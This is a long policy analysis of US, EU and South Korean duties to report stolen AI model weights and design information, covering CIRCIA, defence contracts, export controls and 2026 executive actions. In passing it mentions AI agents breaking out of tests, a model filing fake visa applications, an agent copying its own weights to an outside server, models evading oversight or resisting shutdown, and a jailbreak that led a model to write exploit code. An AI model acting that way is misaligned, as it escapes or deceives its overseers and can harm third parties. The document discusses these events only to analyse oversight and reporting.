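The customer records in case 3 do not affect the duty to report the weights. A developer may have to send separate reports to a data-protection authority about the records, to the AI Office about the weights and to a cyber-response team about the whole intrusion. Unlike a notice to customers, the report to the AI Office must mention the weights, because they are the reason for the report.

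In case 4, none of the state laws applies to Mercor, which does not train frontier models. The stolen methods are also not weights. The Code binds only companies that have signed it. Under NIS2, a cloud provider's reporting duty mainly covers incidents in the systems it uses to provide its services, which may not include a contractor's separate systems. NIS2 does require covered companies to manage the security of their suppliers. A developer could meet part of that duty by including in its contracts a requirement that contractors promptly report intrusions to it, so that it would at least know what had been stolen.

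## Existing duties to report intrusions to security agencies

Some US and South Korean rules, like the trade-secrets test in the EU's NIS2, can require a company to report an intrusion even if nobody is hurt and the intruder takes no personal data. They are meant to help governments learn who is attacking power grids, weapons makers and other sensitive industries, and none was written for AI developers. The broadest is a 2022 US law that would probably require most frontier developers to report stolen weights within three days, but its reporting requirement has not yet taken effect.

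### The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. It requires companies in critical industries to report serious intrusions to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps US companies and government departments defend their networks. Congress left CISA to specify by rule which companies and intrusions the act covers, and no company has to report under the act until that rule is in force.

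CISA published its proposal, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), on 4 April 2024. The act required a final rule within 18 months, by October 2025. CISA missed that deadline and scheduled town hall meetings to hear more views on the proposal's scope and burden (CISA, 2026).

CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), the review was still under way on 11 November, and CISA does not appear to have published the rule since. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Mondaq's *Last Call For Public Comment On DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the draft is not public and that it is unclear how much CISA has changed its 2024 proposal. That proposal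 is therefore the best guide to what the rule will require, though the final version may be narrower.

Until then, CIRCIA does not require AI developers to report the theft of model weights, but they and other private companies can report to CISA voluntarily. On 9 November, the agency introduced a more detailed form for voluntary reports, with questions about malware, hacking techniques and insiders.

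### Whether the rule would cover an AI developer

The proposal applies to organisations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, healthcare, financial services and information technology. An organisation in one of these sectors has to report if it is too big to count as a small business in its industry, or if it meets any of the proposal's specific criteria. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) cites CISA's estimate that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations.

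AI development is not its own sector, so a company that sells access to its models over the internet would normally fall in the information technology sector, as a seller of software and computing services. Any developer that counts as large under the state frontier laws, which use a threshold of $500 million, is well above the small-business limit for software publishers, which is $47 million in annual revenue.

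Three of the specific criteria could also apply to an AI developer of any size:

- It knowingly provides information technology products or services to the federal government.
- It sells software with certain sensitive features, such as privileged access to computing resources. An AI agent that installs programs and changes settings on a customer's machines might qualify.
- It is a defence contractor that already has to report intrusions to the Defense Department.

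These criteria matter because businesses have pressed CISA to cover fewer companies. If CISA dropped the size test but kept the criteria, a developer with federal customers would still have to report. The proposal is most likely to miss a start-up that has raised enough money to train a large model but has little revenue and no government customers. Its weights could be as dangerous as those of a much larger company.

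### Copying without disruption

Under the proposal, a cyber incident is an event that actually jeopardises, without lawful authority, an information system or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information on it. A company has to report the incident only if it is "substantial", which means that it leads to at least one of these results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's system or network
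- a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of its operations
- a disruption of its ability to do business
- unauthorised access to its systems, or to non-public information on them, through a compromised cloud provider, another company that manages its systems or hosts its data, or the supply chain

Copying a file of weights disrupts nothing, since the developer still has the file and its customers notice no change. The developer loses only confidentiality, and the question is whether that loss is substantial.

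CISA's examples suggest that it usually would be. The agency says that the intentional, unauthorised exfiltration of sensitive data, for instance to a flash drive or an online storage account, would likely qualify. This example doesn't involve an outage, a ransom demand or personal data. It also fits theft by an insider, such as Linwei Ding's uploads of Google's files to his personal account.

A developer could object that the definition refers to the confidentiality of a *system or network*, not of one file, but CISA's example would hardly ever qualify on that reading. CISA also says that the type, volume and sensitivity of the data affect whether an incident is substantial. The weights of a leading model are sensitive and very large, but volume is a poor measure of how serious a loss of design information is. A developer couldn't treat the matter as settled, because CISA warns that its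 examples show only what is likely to qualify and that each incident will depend on its facts.

Under the proposal, a developer does not have to report a successful break-in by security testers it hired. It also does not have to report an extortionist's threat of disruption that never materialises, unless it pays the extortionist. Companies must report ransom payments within 24 hours, even when the attack was not substantial. A developer that paid a hacker not to publish its weights would probably have to report the payment.

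### What CISA would receive and how it could use it

The company has 72 hours to report from the time it reasonably believes that a substantial incident has occurred. If the information is available, the report must state:

- when the intrusion began and when the company detected it
- which systems the intruder reached, and through which weaknesses
- what defences the company had in place
- who the company believes was responsible
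- what categories of information the intruder accessed or took
- any known effect on national security

Unlike a notice under California's breach law, the report would have to mention the weights. Until the incident was over, the developer would have to send updates when it learned something important. It would also have to keep its logs and other evidence for at least two years after its last required report.

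The proposal protects companies that report in several ways. The public cannot obtain the report under freedom of information laws, and submitting it does not waive trade-secret protection. Regulators, including state regulators, may not use information obtained solely from the report to penalise the company, unless they accept reports to CISA as meeting their own reporting rules. Nobody can sue the company merely for submitting the report, and courts may not admit the report as evidence.

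None of the three state frontier laws offers comparable protection. But the ban on using material as evidence covers only the report and documents created solely to prepare it. The developer's server logs, its engineers' emails and any forensic study it commissioned for another purpose remain available to a plaintiff. Customers or investors who learned of the theft another way could still sue over poor security.

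CISA may share a report with other federal agencies only for certain purposes, including identifying the source of a threat, preventing death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes. The listed crimes include espionage and trade-secret theft, so the FBI could use a developer's report to investigate stolen weights.

Companies object that they would have to report the same incident several times. The proposal lets CISA accept a report made to another federal agency if the two agencies have a suitable agreement. At the 2026 town halls, businesses asked for wider use of this exception and complained about the 72-hour deadline. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) concludes from CISA's cautious replies that the final rule may do little to align reporting requirements.

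### Requests and subpoenas

The proposal sets no fine for failing to report. If CISA has reason to believe that a company has concealed an incident, for example because of a press report, it can send the company a request for information. If the company doesn't answer adequately, the director of CISA can issue a subpoena once 72 hours have passed since the request. A court can enforce the subpoena and punish a refusal as contempt.

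If a government contractor fails to comply, CISA can also refer it to the official who decides whether to bar companies from federal work, according to Fisher Phillips' *New Federal Cybersecurity Reporting Rules are on Their Way*.

A company that waits for a subpoena also loses the protections. Suppose a newspaper reports a rumour that someone has stolen a developer's weights, and CISA sends the developer a request for information on Monday morning. A full answer on Wednesday would have the same protections as a report submitted on time. If the developer ignores the request, CISA can issue a subpoena from Thursday morning, and can pass whatever it obtains that way to prosecutors or regulators to use against the developer.

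This arrangement encourages companies to cooperate once CISA suspects an intrusion, but it gives them much less reason to report one unprompted, because a company that stays silent until CISA asks can still get the protections. Since outsiders are unlikely to learn of a theft of weights, a developer with no government contracts would risk little by not reporting it.

### Defence contracts

Companies that work for the US military must report intrusions under clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Defense Department's purchasing rules. The department includes this clause in most contracts, but not in those solely for standard off-the-shelf products.

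A contractor must report a cyber incident to the Department of Defense within 72 hours of discovering it if the incident affects "covered defense information", a system that holds such information, or the contractor's ability to provide support that the contract designates as operationally critical. Covered defense information is unclassified information that law or government policy requires contractors to protect. Either the department supplied it for the contract, or the contractor collected or produced it while doing the work. Technical data about a weapon is a typical example.

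A contractor must report an intrusion that may have exposed the information, even if it cannot yet show that the intruder copied anything. It must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and give the department any malware it finds. Under the department's rules, a report is not by itself evidence that the contractor's security was inadequate.

All of this depends on whether the incident involves the government's information or work. A developer normally trains its commercial models with its own money, to sell to everyone. The weights of these models are neither supplied by the department nor produced for the contract, so they can fall outside the clause even if the department is one of the developer's largest customers.

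A theft of weights would be reportable in two situations. The first is the theft of a version of the model that the developer has trained for the department on protected military data. The second is the theft of ordinary commercial weights from a system that also holds covered defence information, because the clause covers incidents affecting that system. Contractors often keep defence data on separate networks, partly so that fewer of their systems have to meet the department's security standards. This separation also makes a theft of commercial weights less likely to be reportable.

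A separate regulation requires a similar reporting duty in all types of agreement under which a company handles covered defence information. The duty can therefore apply to agreements that are not ordinary procurement contracts, such as the one worth up to $200 million that the department awarded OpenAI in June 2025 to develop prototypes.

Companies cleared to handle classified information have further duties under Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They must report any loss or suspected compromise of classified information to the agency that supervises their clearance. They must also tell the Defense Department immediately about a cyber incident on a system approved for classified work. Most commercial models are not classified, so these duties would rarely apply to their weights.

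Part 117 requires cleared contractors to report promptly to the FBI any information about actual, probable or possible espionage at any of their locations. The text does not limit this duty to classified information. If a cleared developer suspected that a foreign intelligence service had copied its commercial weights, it would have difficulty justifying not telling the FBI.

The developer would still decide whether espionage was possible. In 2023, OpenAI's executives concluded that the person who hacked the company was a private individual. A company that sincerely believed this could argue that it had nothing to report. In addition, the duty applies to the company that holds the clearance, which in a large group may be a subsidiary that does government work, while the parent company holds the weights.

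### Export controls on model weights

In January 2025, the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that treated some model weights much like sensitive military technology. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold the state frontier laws use. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with exceptions for developers from the United States and some of its allies. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

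Even if the rule had stayed in force, it would not have given developers a general duty to report theft. Under the export regulations, an export is the sending or taking of an item out of the United States, or the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country (a "deemed export"). When a hacker in another country copies a file, the hacker takes it out of the United States. The developer would have broken the export rules only if it had itself sent or released the weights without a required licence. Poor security might raise questions about the developer's conduct, but it would not normally make the theft an export by the developer.

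The department's Bureau of Industry and Security encourages companies to voluntarily disclose their own violations and reduces penalties for those that do. It can also treat a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation as an aggravating factor. A developer that has only been the victim of a theft has no violation to disclose, but its investigation might uncover one, for instance if it found that a foreign contractor had seen controlled chip designs without a licence. The developer would then have reason to report the contractor's access, but not necessarily the theft that led to the discovery.

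### The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In 2026, the government showed that it could restrict a particular model without a general rule on weights. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both, inside and outside the United States.

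Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the security concern in detail. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Dasgupta's *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (2026) gives the Export Administration Regulations as the letter's legal basis. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the letter as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

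The order followed the discovery of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, not a theft. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested older and less capable models and found they could do the same. It then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

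The Commerce Department eased the restrictions on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowing a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 without an export licence. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

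The directive controlled who could use the models while the weights stayed with Anthropic. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) asks whether the export in such a case is the weights, the act of running the model or the capability itself. The regulations clearly cover sending a file, but they are much harder to apply to a model that people query online. Hoefer also mentions a report, based on a single source, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says the government never raised this with it. Even if accurate, the report describes access to the model, not theft of its weights.

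The government did not learn of the problem through a reporting duty. Reddie writes that the information came from an Amazon researcher and reached officials through the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon could examine Fable 5 because it had access to the model. Outsiders do not have access to unreleased models.

After the restrictions ended, Anthropic promised to notify the government when it identified significant jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) or patterns of misuse. Anthropic did not mention stolen weights or design information in that promise.

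The episode may also make developers more cautious about voluntarily reporting problems. Anthropic lost the use of its two newest models within hours, over a weakness it considered minor. Another developer might fear a similar order if it told the government that its weights had been stolen, even though restricting its customers would not recover the weights.

### South Korea's national core technologies

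South Korea ties a reporting duty to the protected technology itself. Under its 2006 Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology, the industry minister designates "national core technologies", whose leak abroad could seriously harm national security or the economy. The list has more than 70 entries in fields such as semiconductors, displays, shipbuilding and nuclear power.

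The head of an organisation that holds a designated technology must immediately report any actual or likely theft of it, or any other acquisition or disclosure that the act prohibits. The report goes to the industry ministry and to the country's intelligence and investigative agencies, which must then take the necessary measures. The duty applies whether or not the incident involves personal data, causes injury or lowers the company's share price. The organisation does not have to estimate how harmful the loss will be, because the state has already decided that the technology is important.

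An organisation that fails to report faces an administrative fine of up to 10 million won, or about $7,000. Someone who leaks a national core technology for use abroad faces at least three years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won, 650 times as much. The fine for not reporting is trivial for a large company, but the organisation may have stronger reasons to report, such as wanting the intelligence service's help or protecting its relationship with the ministry.

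The versions of the ministry's list published up to 2025 covered some of the chips that AI systems use, but no entry clearly included the weights or training methods of large language models. The list would therefore not have required a Korean developer to report the theft of such a model. The ministry revises the list from time to time and could add weights and training methods.

The duty also covers "industrial technology" that an organisation develops in a state-funded research project. This could include large AI models, because the South Korean government supports their domestic developers. However, the act defines industrial technology as technology that the authorities have designated, announced or certified under a relevant law, so state funding alone does not trigger the duty.

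The Korean approach would be fairly simple to extend to weights. A ministry could designate the unpublished weights of every model above a certain size, and each developer would know in advance which files were covered. Design information is much harder to list. An entry for "methods of training large language models" would include many techniques already published in research papers. A more precise entry could reveal the secret it was supposed to protect, and might be out of date within months. Designation suits chip manufacturing better, because a production process can remain valuable for years.

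### The four cases

The table assumes that CISA adopts its proposal unchanged, that the proposal covers the developer, and that South Korea has designated both the weights and the methods. Only the defence-contract duties could apply to a US developer today.

| Case | CIRCIA proposal | Defence contracts | Export controls | South Korean law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights of an unreleased model | Report within 72 hours | Usually no report | No report | Report immediately |
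| 2. Design information from an internal forum | Depends on the material and how the intruder got in | Usually no report | No report | Report if the material includes designated methods |
| 3. Weights and customer account records | One report about both | Usually no report | No report | Report about the weights |
| 4. Training methods held by a contractor | Unclear for the developer | Usually no report | No report | Report by the contractor, and probably by the developer |

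In case 2, CIRCIA could, oddly, give the developer a much clearer duty to report when the fault lies with a supplier than when an employee is tricked, even though the intruder learns the same things either way. If he reads the forum with a password an employee was tricked into revealing, the developer has to decide whether the loss of confidentiality is substantial, and could reasonably hesitate. If he gets in through a tampered software update, access to any non-public information on the developer's systems is enough to trigger the duty.

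In case 2, a developer that is a cleared defence contractor would probably have to tell the FBI if it had evidence pointing to a foreign state, even if the forum contained nothing classified. The customer records in case 3 would not affect that duty, but they would strengthen the argument under CIRCIA that the loss of confidentiality was substantial.

Case 4 is difficult under CIRCIA because the intruder never enters the developer's systems. The proposed rule requires a report only from a covered company that itself suffers a substantial incident. The hackers who breached Mercor used tampered code in LiteLLM, a supply-chain compromise, so Mercor would have to report if the rule covered it. That would depend on its size, its customers and whether its business belonged to a critical sector. The developer could argue that its own systems were untouched, but CISA might respond that a contractor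 storing the developer's methods was hosting the developer's data.

Defence contracts deal with this problem more directly by requiring a contractor to pass the reporting clause on to any subcontractor whose work involves covered defence information. The subcontractor must then report an intrusion to the Defense Department and give the report number to the company above it. If the stolen training methods were covered defence information, both the department and the developer would learn of the theft. If they were ordinary commercial methods, the developer would again depend on its own agreement with the contractor to find out.

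## The reporting channel the US government began building for AI developers in 2026

The US government has twice tried to get reports specifically from AI developers. An order that President Joe Biden signed in 2023 required developers to report how they protected their weights, but it lasted less than 15 months. The Trump administration began a new attempt in October 2026, after AI agents had broken out of several tests. By early December it had demanded that developers report incidents and had chosen an official to design a process, but Congress had passed no law to back the demand.

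### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. The companies had to report on:

- their training of such models, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers
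- who owned and possessed the weights, and what physical and digital security protected them
- the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model do harm

Until the department wrote its own definition, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that the state frontier laws later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

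The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law best known for letting the president put military orders ahead of civilian ones. Section 705 also lets the president demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial capacity. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime, though the maximum fine is only $10,000. If a company asks for confidentiality, the government can't publish its answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Critics, including Republicans in Congress, argued that Biden was stretching a law on wartime production to regulate software.

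In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required developers to report every quarter whether they were training a model above the threshold or planned to within six months. The department would then have sent them questions on the topics in the order, and they would have had 30 days to answer. The department expected the rule to affect no more than about 15 companies.

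Under the rule, officials would have learned how well developers guarded their weights, but the rule was not designed to alert them to a theft. Suppose an intruder had copied a developer's weights on 16 January, the day after a quarterly notice was due. The next notice would have been due on 15 April, almost three months later, and would have covered only the developer's training activity. The theft would have come up only in the developer's answers to the department's subsequent questions, and only if those questions were broad enough.

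President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalised the rule. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a president can order another compulsory survey as long as section 705 is in force. Congress has to renew most of the act every few years.

### The demand of 9 October 2026

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, on 4 October 2026. His administration calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

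On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications that one of its models had submitted during testing. The task force responded the next day in a statement to the news site Axios. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the task force told AI companies to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, and called this a national-security obligation rather than a voluntary step. *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish news report by RMF24, quotes more of the statement, including that notifying and repairing harm is not optional. The task force also expected companies to cooperate fully with federal and state police, and warned that it would not tolerate late reports.

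According to both accounts, the statement did not specify any penalties, and neither account mentions a statute. Without one, the demand is hard to enforce, because a president needs authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress to impose a duty on a private company. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1952, when it stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Section 705 could authorize an order to report, but the administration would have to invoke it.

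Clayton's remarks suggest that the duty was not yet settled. He said in a television interview on 17 October, eight days after the statement, that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that he cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting.

Kupor has said that the task force will rely on existing criminal and civil law, working with the Justice Department, the FTC and the SEC. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI* reports that legal experts doubt this will work well, because legislators did not write product-liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. Those laws are even less suited to stolen weights. Anti-hacking law lets prosecutors charge the thief, but it doesn't require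 the developer, as the victim, to report the theft.

An old federal crime, misprision of felony, comes closer to a duty to disclose. Anyone who knows of a felony and conceals it from the authorities can go to prison for up to three years. Stealing weights would normally be a felony, but the courts require an active step to hide the crime, so someone who only stays silent does not commit misprision.

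In 2016, while the FTC was investigating Uber's security, hackers took the personal data of about 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000, and they signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former head of security, of obstructing the FTC and of misprision, the crime of knowing about a felony and taking steps to conceal it. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. A developer that paid a thief to sign a similar lie about its weights would also risk conviction, but one that told nobody about the theft, and was never asked, probably would not.

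A company that does answer the task force's questions commits a crime if it knowingly makes a materially false statement. The government also has plenty of informal influence. It buys AI services, and in June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models within hours. A developer might therefore obey the October demand even if its lawyers considered it unenforceable.

The Justice Department has since set up an AI task force that includes the FBI and the National Security Division. According to National Law Review, the task force is responsible under its founding memorandum of 13 October for coordinating investigations and developing guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance measures. The memorandum also mentions protecting America's lead in AI from foreign states and criminal organisations, so the task force would be a natural place to report stolen weights.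 But the memorandum imposes no duties on developers, only on prosecutors, who may have to tell the task force about new investigations.

### The process Emil Michael is designing

The Super Intelligence Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and put Michael in charge of designing a way for AI companies to report incidents. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. According to a White House account cited by Bloomberg, attendees did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

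In their ordinary sense, "breaches" and "hacks" would cover an outsider who copies a model's weights, and probably also an intruder who reads a staff forum. As Hoefer points out, the task force's remit is wider than the guidance that three federal agencies published the day after the meeting. That guidance deals with models that break their operators' limits.

But most of the choices that determine what a reporting duty achieves are not yet public, including what triggers a report, when it is due, what it contains and which officials may see it. The task force adopted its charter at the October meeting, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology, ending on 12 February 2027.

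Much of the task force's other work concerns the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. Officials met representatives of the six companies on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Neither deadline is for starting the reporting process.

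An auditor might still discover a theft if its work included logs that recorded someone copying the weights. The company would then find it harder to keep the theft secret. Whether the auditor could tell the government would depend on its contract with the company.

### The guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published on 16 October, lists ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. The agencies call all ten voluntary. The practices include notifying the government, coordinating with affected parties and informing the public.

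The term "control incident" comes from the guidance and refers to an event in which an AI system breaks its operator's limits. The guidance also defines a control near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The agencies contrast control incidents with cybersecurity incidents, which federal law defines more broadly. An event that endangers the confidentiality of information without lawful authority is a cybersecurity incident, whoever or whatever causes it. An outsider's theft of weights is clearly a cybersecurity incident, but it is neither a control incident nor a near-miss.

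The term used for an incident affects where the report goes. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should meet any legal duties, including duties to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and voluntarily share information about control incidents and near-misses with two specialist centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA. But Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* notes that only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA until the rule under CIRCIA takes effect.

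Under the guidance, a developer should tell NIST and the NSA if an AI agent under test tries to send a copy of its own weights to an outside server, even if a firewall blocks the attempt. If a hacker uses an engineer's stolen password to steal the same weights, the developer may choose to report the theft to CISA through the ordinary voluntary process.

The guidance does not call for the developer to also report the hacker to the NSA, but the developer is free to do so, and might well if it suspected a foreign state. The two specialist centres would also be well placed to judge what the stolen model could do.

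NIST intends to update its main guide to incident response and may divide it into two parts, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and the other would cover misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. Earlier NIST slides put any hostile compromise of an AI system's security properties under the heading "AI Under Attack". Stealing weights compromises their confidentiality, so it would belong in the part on cybersecurity incidents. The update could give developers a standard way to describe a theft, but NIST guides do not oblige private companies to report one.

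### The November recommendation on liability

In November the task force changed its approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force advised federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that voluntarily disclose critical security incidents over the next 12 months. Officials at the closed meeting reportedly said that the agencies' existing standards for taking action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information. They also suggested the limits could last longer than a year.

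This account calls for some caution. Emergent, a software company, published the article on its own website, and the article attributes its main points to an unnamed administration official. It dates the meeting to 14 November, a Saturday, but also says the meeting was on a Thursday, which would be 12 November.

If the account is right, the task force was now describing reports as voluntary, a month after calling them obligatory. The two positions may be consistent, because a government can want every incident reported and still decide that a promise will work better than a threat. But the promise makes most sense if officials doubted that they could punish developers for not reporting.

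The recommendation would protect a company only from agencies that had adopted it. If a developer reported stolen weights in January 2027 and the FTC had adopted the limit, the FTC might decide not to penalise the developer for poor security. The developer's customers could still sue, because a federal agency can't give up other people's claims. State attorneys general and European regulators could also still act. If the developer was a listed company and the theft was material, it would still have to tell investors, unless the SEC changed its rule.

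The 12-month period is also short for this kind of crime. Google took about 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's first uploads. If an intruder copied weights in December 2026 and the developer took equally long to notice, the developer would find out in July 2028, about eight months after the period had ended. A limit that ran from the discovery of a theft would avoid this problem.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

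Companies that share technical information about attacks already have some protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. As of early December 2026, the act was due to expire on 11 December unless Congress renewed it. It also lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025.

Reporting under the act is voluntary. The act protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators" with the government or one another. These include the address of a malicious server, the method an intruder used, the harm an incident has caused, and a description of the information taken. The act would therefore protect a developer that told the government an intruder had copied its weights and explained how. The developer would not have to hand over the weights or describe the model's design.

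Several protections follow from sharing in this way:

- Nobody can sue the company for the act of sharing.
- The company keeps its trade-secret rights in what it has shared.
- The public cannot obtain the information under freedom of information laws.
- Federal and state regulators may not use the information for enforcement action against the company's lawful activities.
- Competitors can exchange information about threats without breaking antitrust law.

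The government may use what it receives to investigate certain crimes, including espionage and the theft of trade secrets. The act doesn't stop customers or investors from suing over the intrusion itself, and it doesn't protect a company's internal e-mails about what went wrong.

With a few exceptions, the protection from lawsuits covers information sent to the government only if it goes through the system run by the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. The president can designate another agency to run a similar system, but the act excludes the Defense Department, including the NSA. Michael works at the Defense Department, and if his process had developers report straight to the Pentagon, they could lose this protection unless they also used the Homeland Security system. The loss might not matter much for a theft that involved only weights, since few people would have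 grounds to sue a developer merely for reporting it. It would matter more if the report contained customers' data.

The act's future depends mainly on the annual defence bill. Riley reported in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* that 35 trade groups wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November asking them to keep the House version's section 1706, which would renew the act for ten years. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212. A vote to move the Senate's version forward failed the same month, and the two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

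If the act expires, information that companies have already shared keeps its protection, so a report sent on 10 December would be better protected than the same report sent on 12 December. After that, a developer could turn to an older federal programme that, according to Infosecurity Magazine, can protect voluntary reports to CISA from disclosure. That programme covers only information about the security of critical infrastructure, however, and a developer might have to argue that its unreleased model qualifies.

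### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill would require developers to report stolen weights. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* reprints his announcement, which explains how the bill would work.

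The Commerce Department would designate models whose capabilities could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. It would set the thresholds after consulting developers, researchers and security officials. A developer of a designated model would have to report to the department within seven days of discovering any of these:

- a model's attempt to evade human oversight or resist being shut down
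- unauthorised access to the model's weights, or their theft
- capabilities that could help someone attack critical infrastructure
- evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI by itself
- other risks, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats

The item on weights does not require a death or injury, which is the main difference from the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It also covers access without copying, so a developer would have to report an intruder who opened the weights file even if it could not tell from the logs whether the intruder had downloaded it.

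For the most serious incidents, the department would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders and the chairs of the relevant committees. One example Moran gives is evidence of a serious risk to public safety, so the theft of a model that could help make biological weapons would probably qualify. A report that an ordinary chatbot had been stolen might go no further than the department.

Developers could send a short first report and add to it later. The bill would protect sensitive, classified and security-related information while letting the department share it with intelligence agencies and the police. This confidentiality would not itself limit a developer's liability. Moran's announcement does not mention any protection from regulators or lawsuits, or any penalty for failing to report.

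The list does not mention design information. Moran describes the bill as covering "security breaches" in general, which could include the theft of training methods, but the specific item on the list concerns weights. A developer whose research notes were stolen could reasonably conclude that it had no duty to report the theft, unless the notes revealed one of the dangerous capabilities on the list.

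The designation system could also create a gap for unreleased models. If the duty began only once the department had designated a model, a developer whose weights were stolen in the weeks between the end of training and the department's decision might not have to report the theft. Applying the duty automatically to any model that met the published thresholds would narrow the gap, although a developer might not know what its model could do until after testing.

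Supporters see the bill as a modest step. Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, said it would give the government a reliable view of dangerous capabilities without dictating how companies innovate. One possible objection is that the list mixes events with abilities. A developer may discover worrying capabilities gradually, over months of testing, which would make it hard to tell when the seven days began. The item on stolen weights would be among the easiest to follow, because a theft is a single event with a date.

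### Congress after the November elections

The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new members take office in January. Moran would then have to reintroduce it as a member of the minority party. The Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

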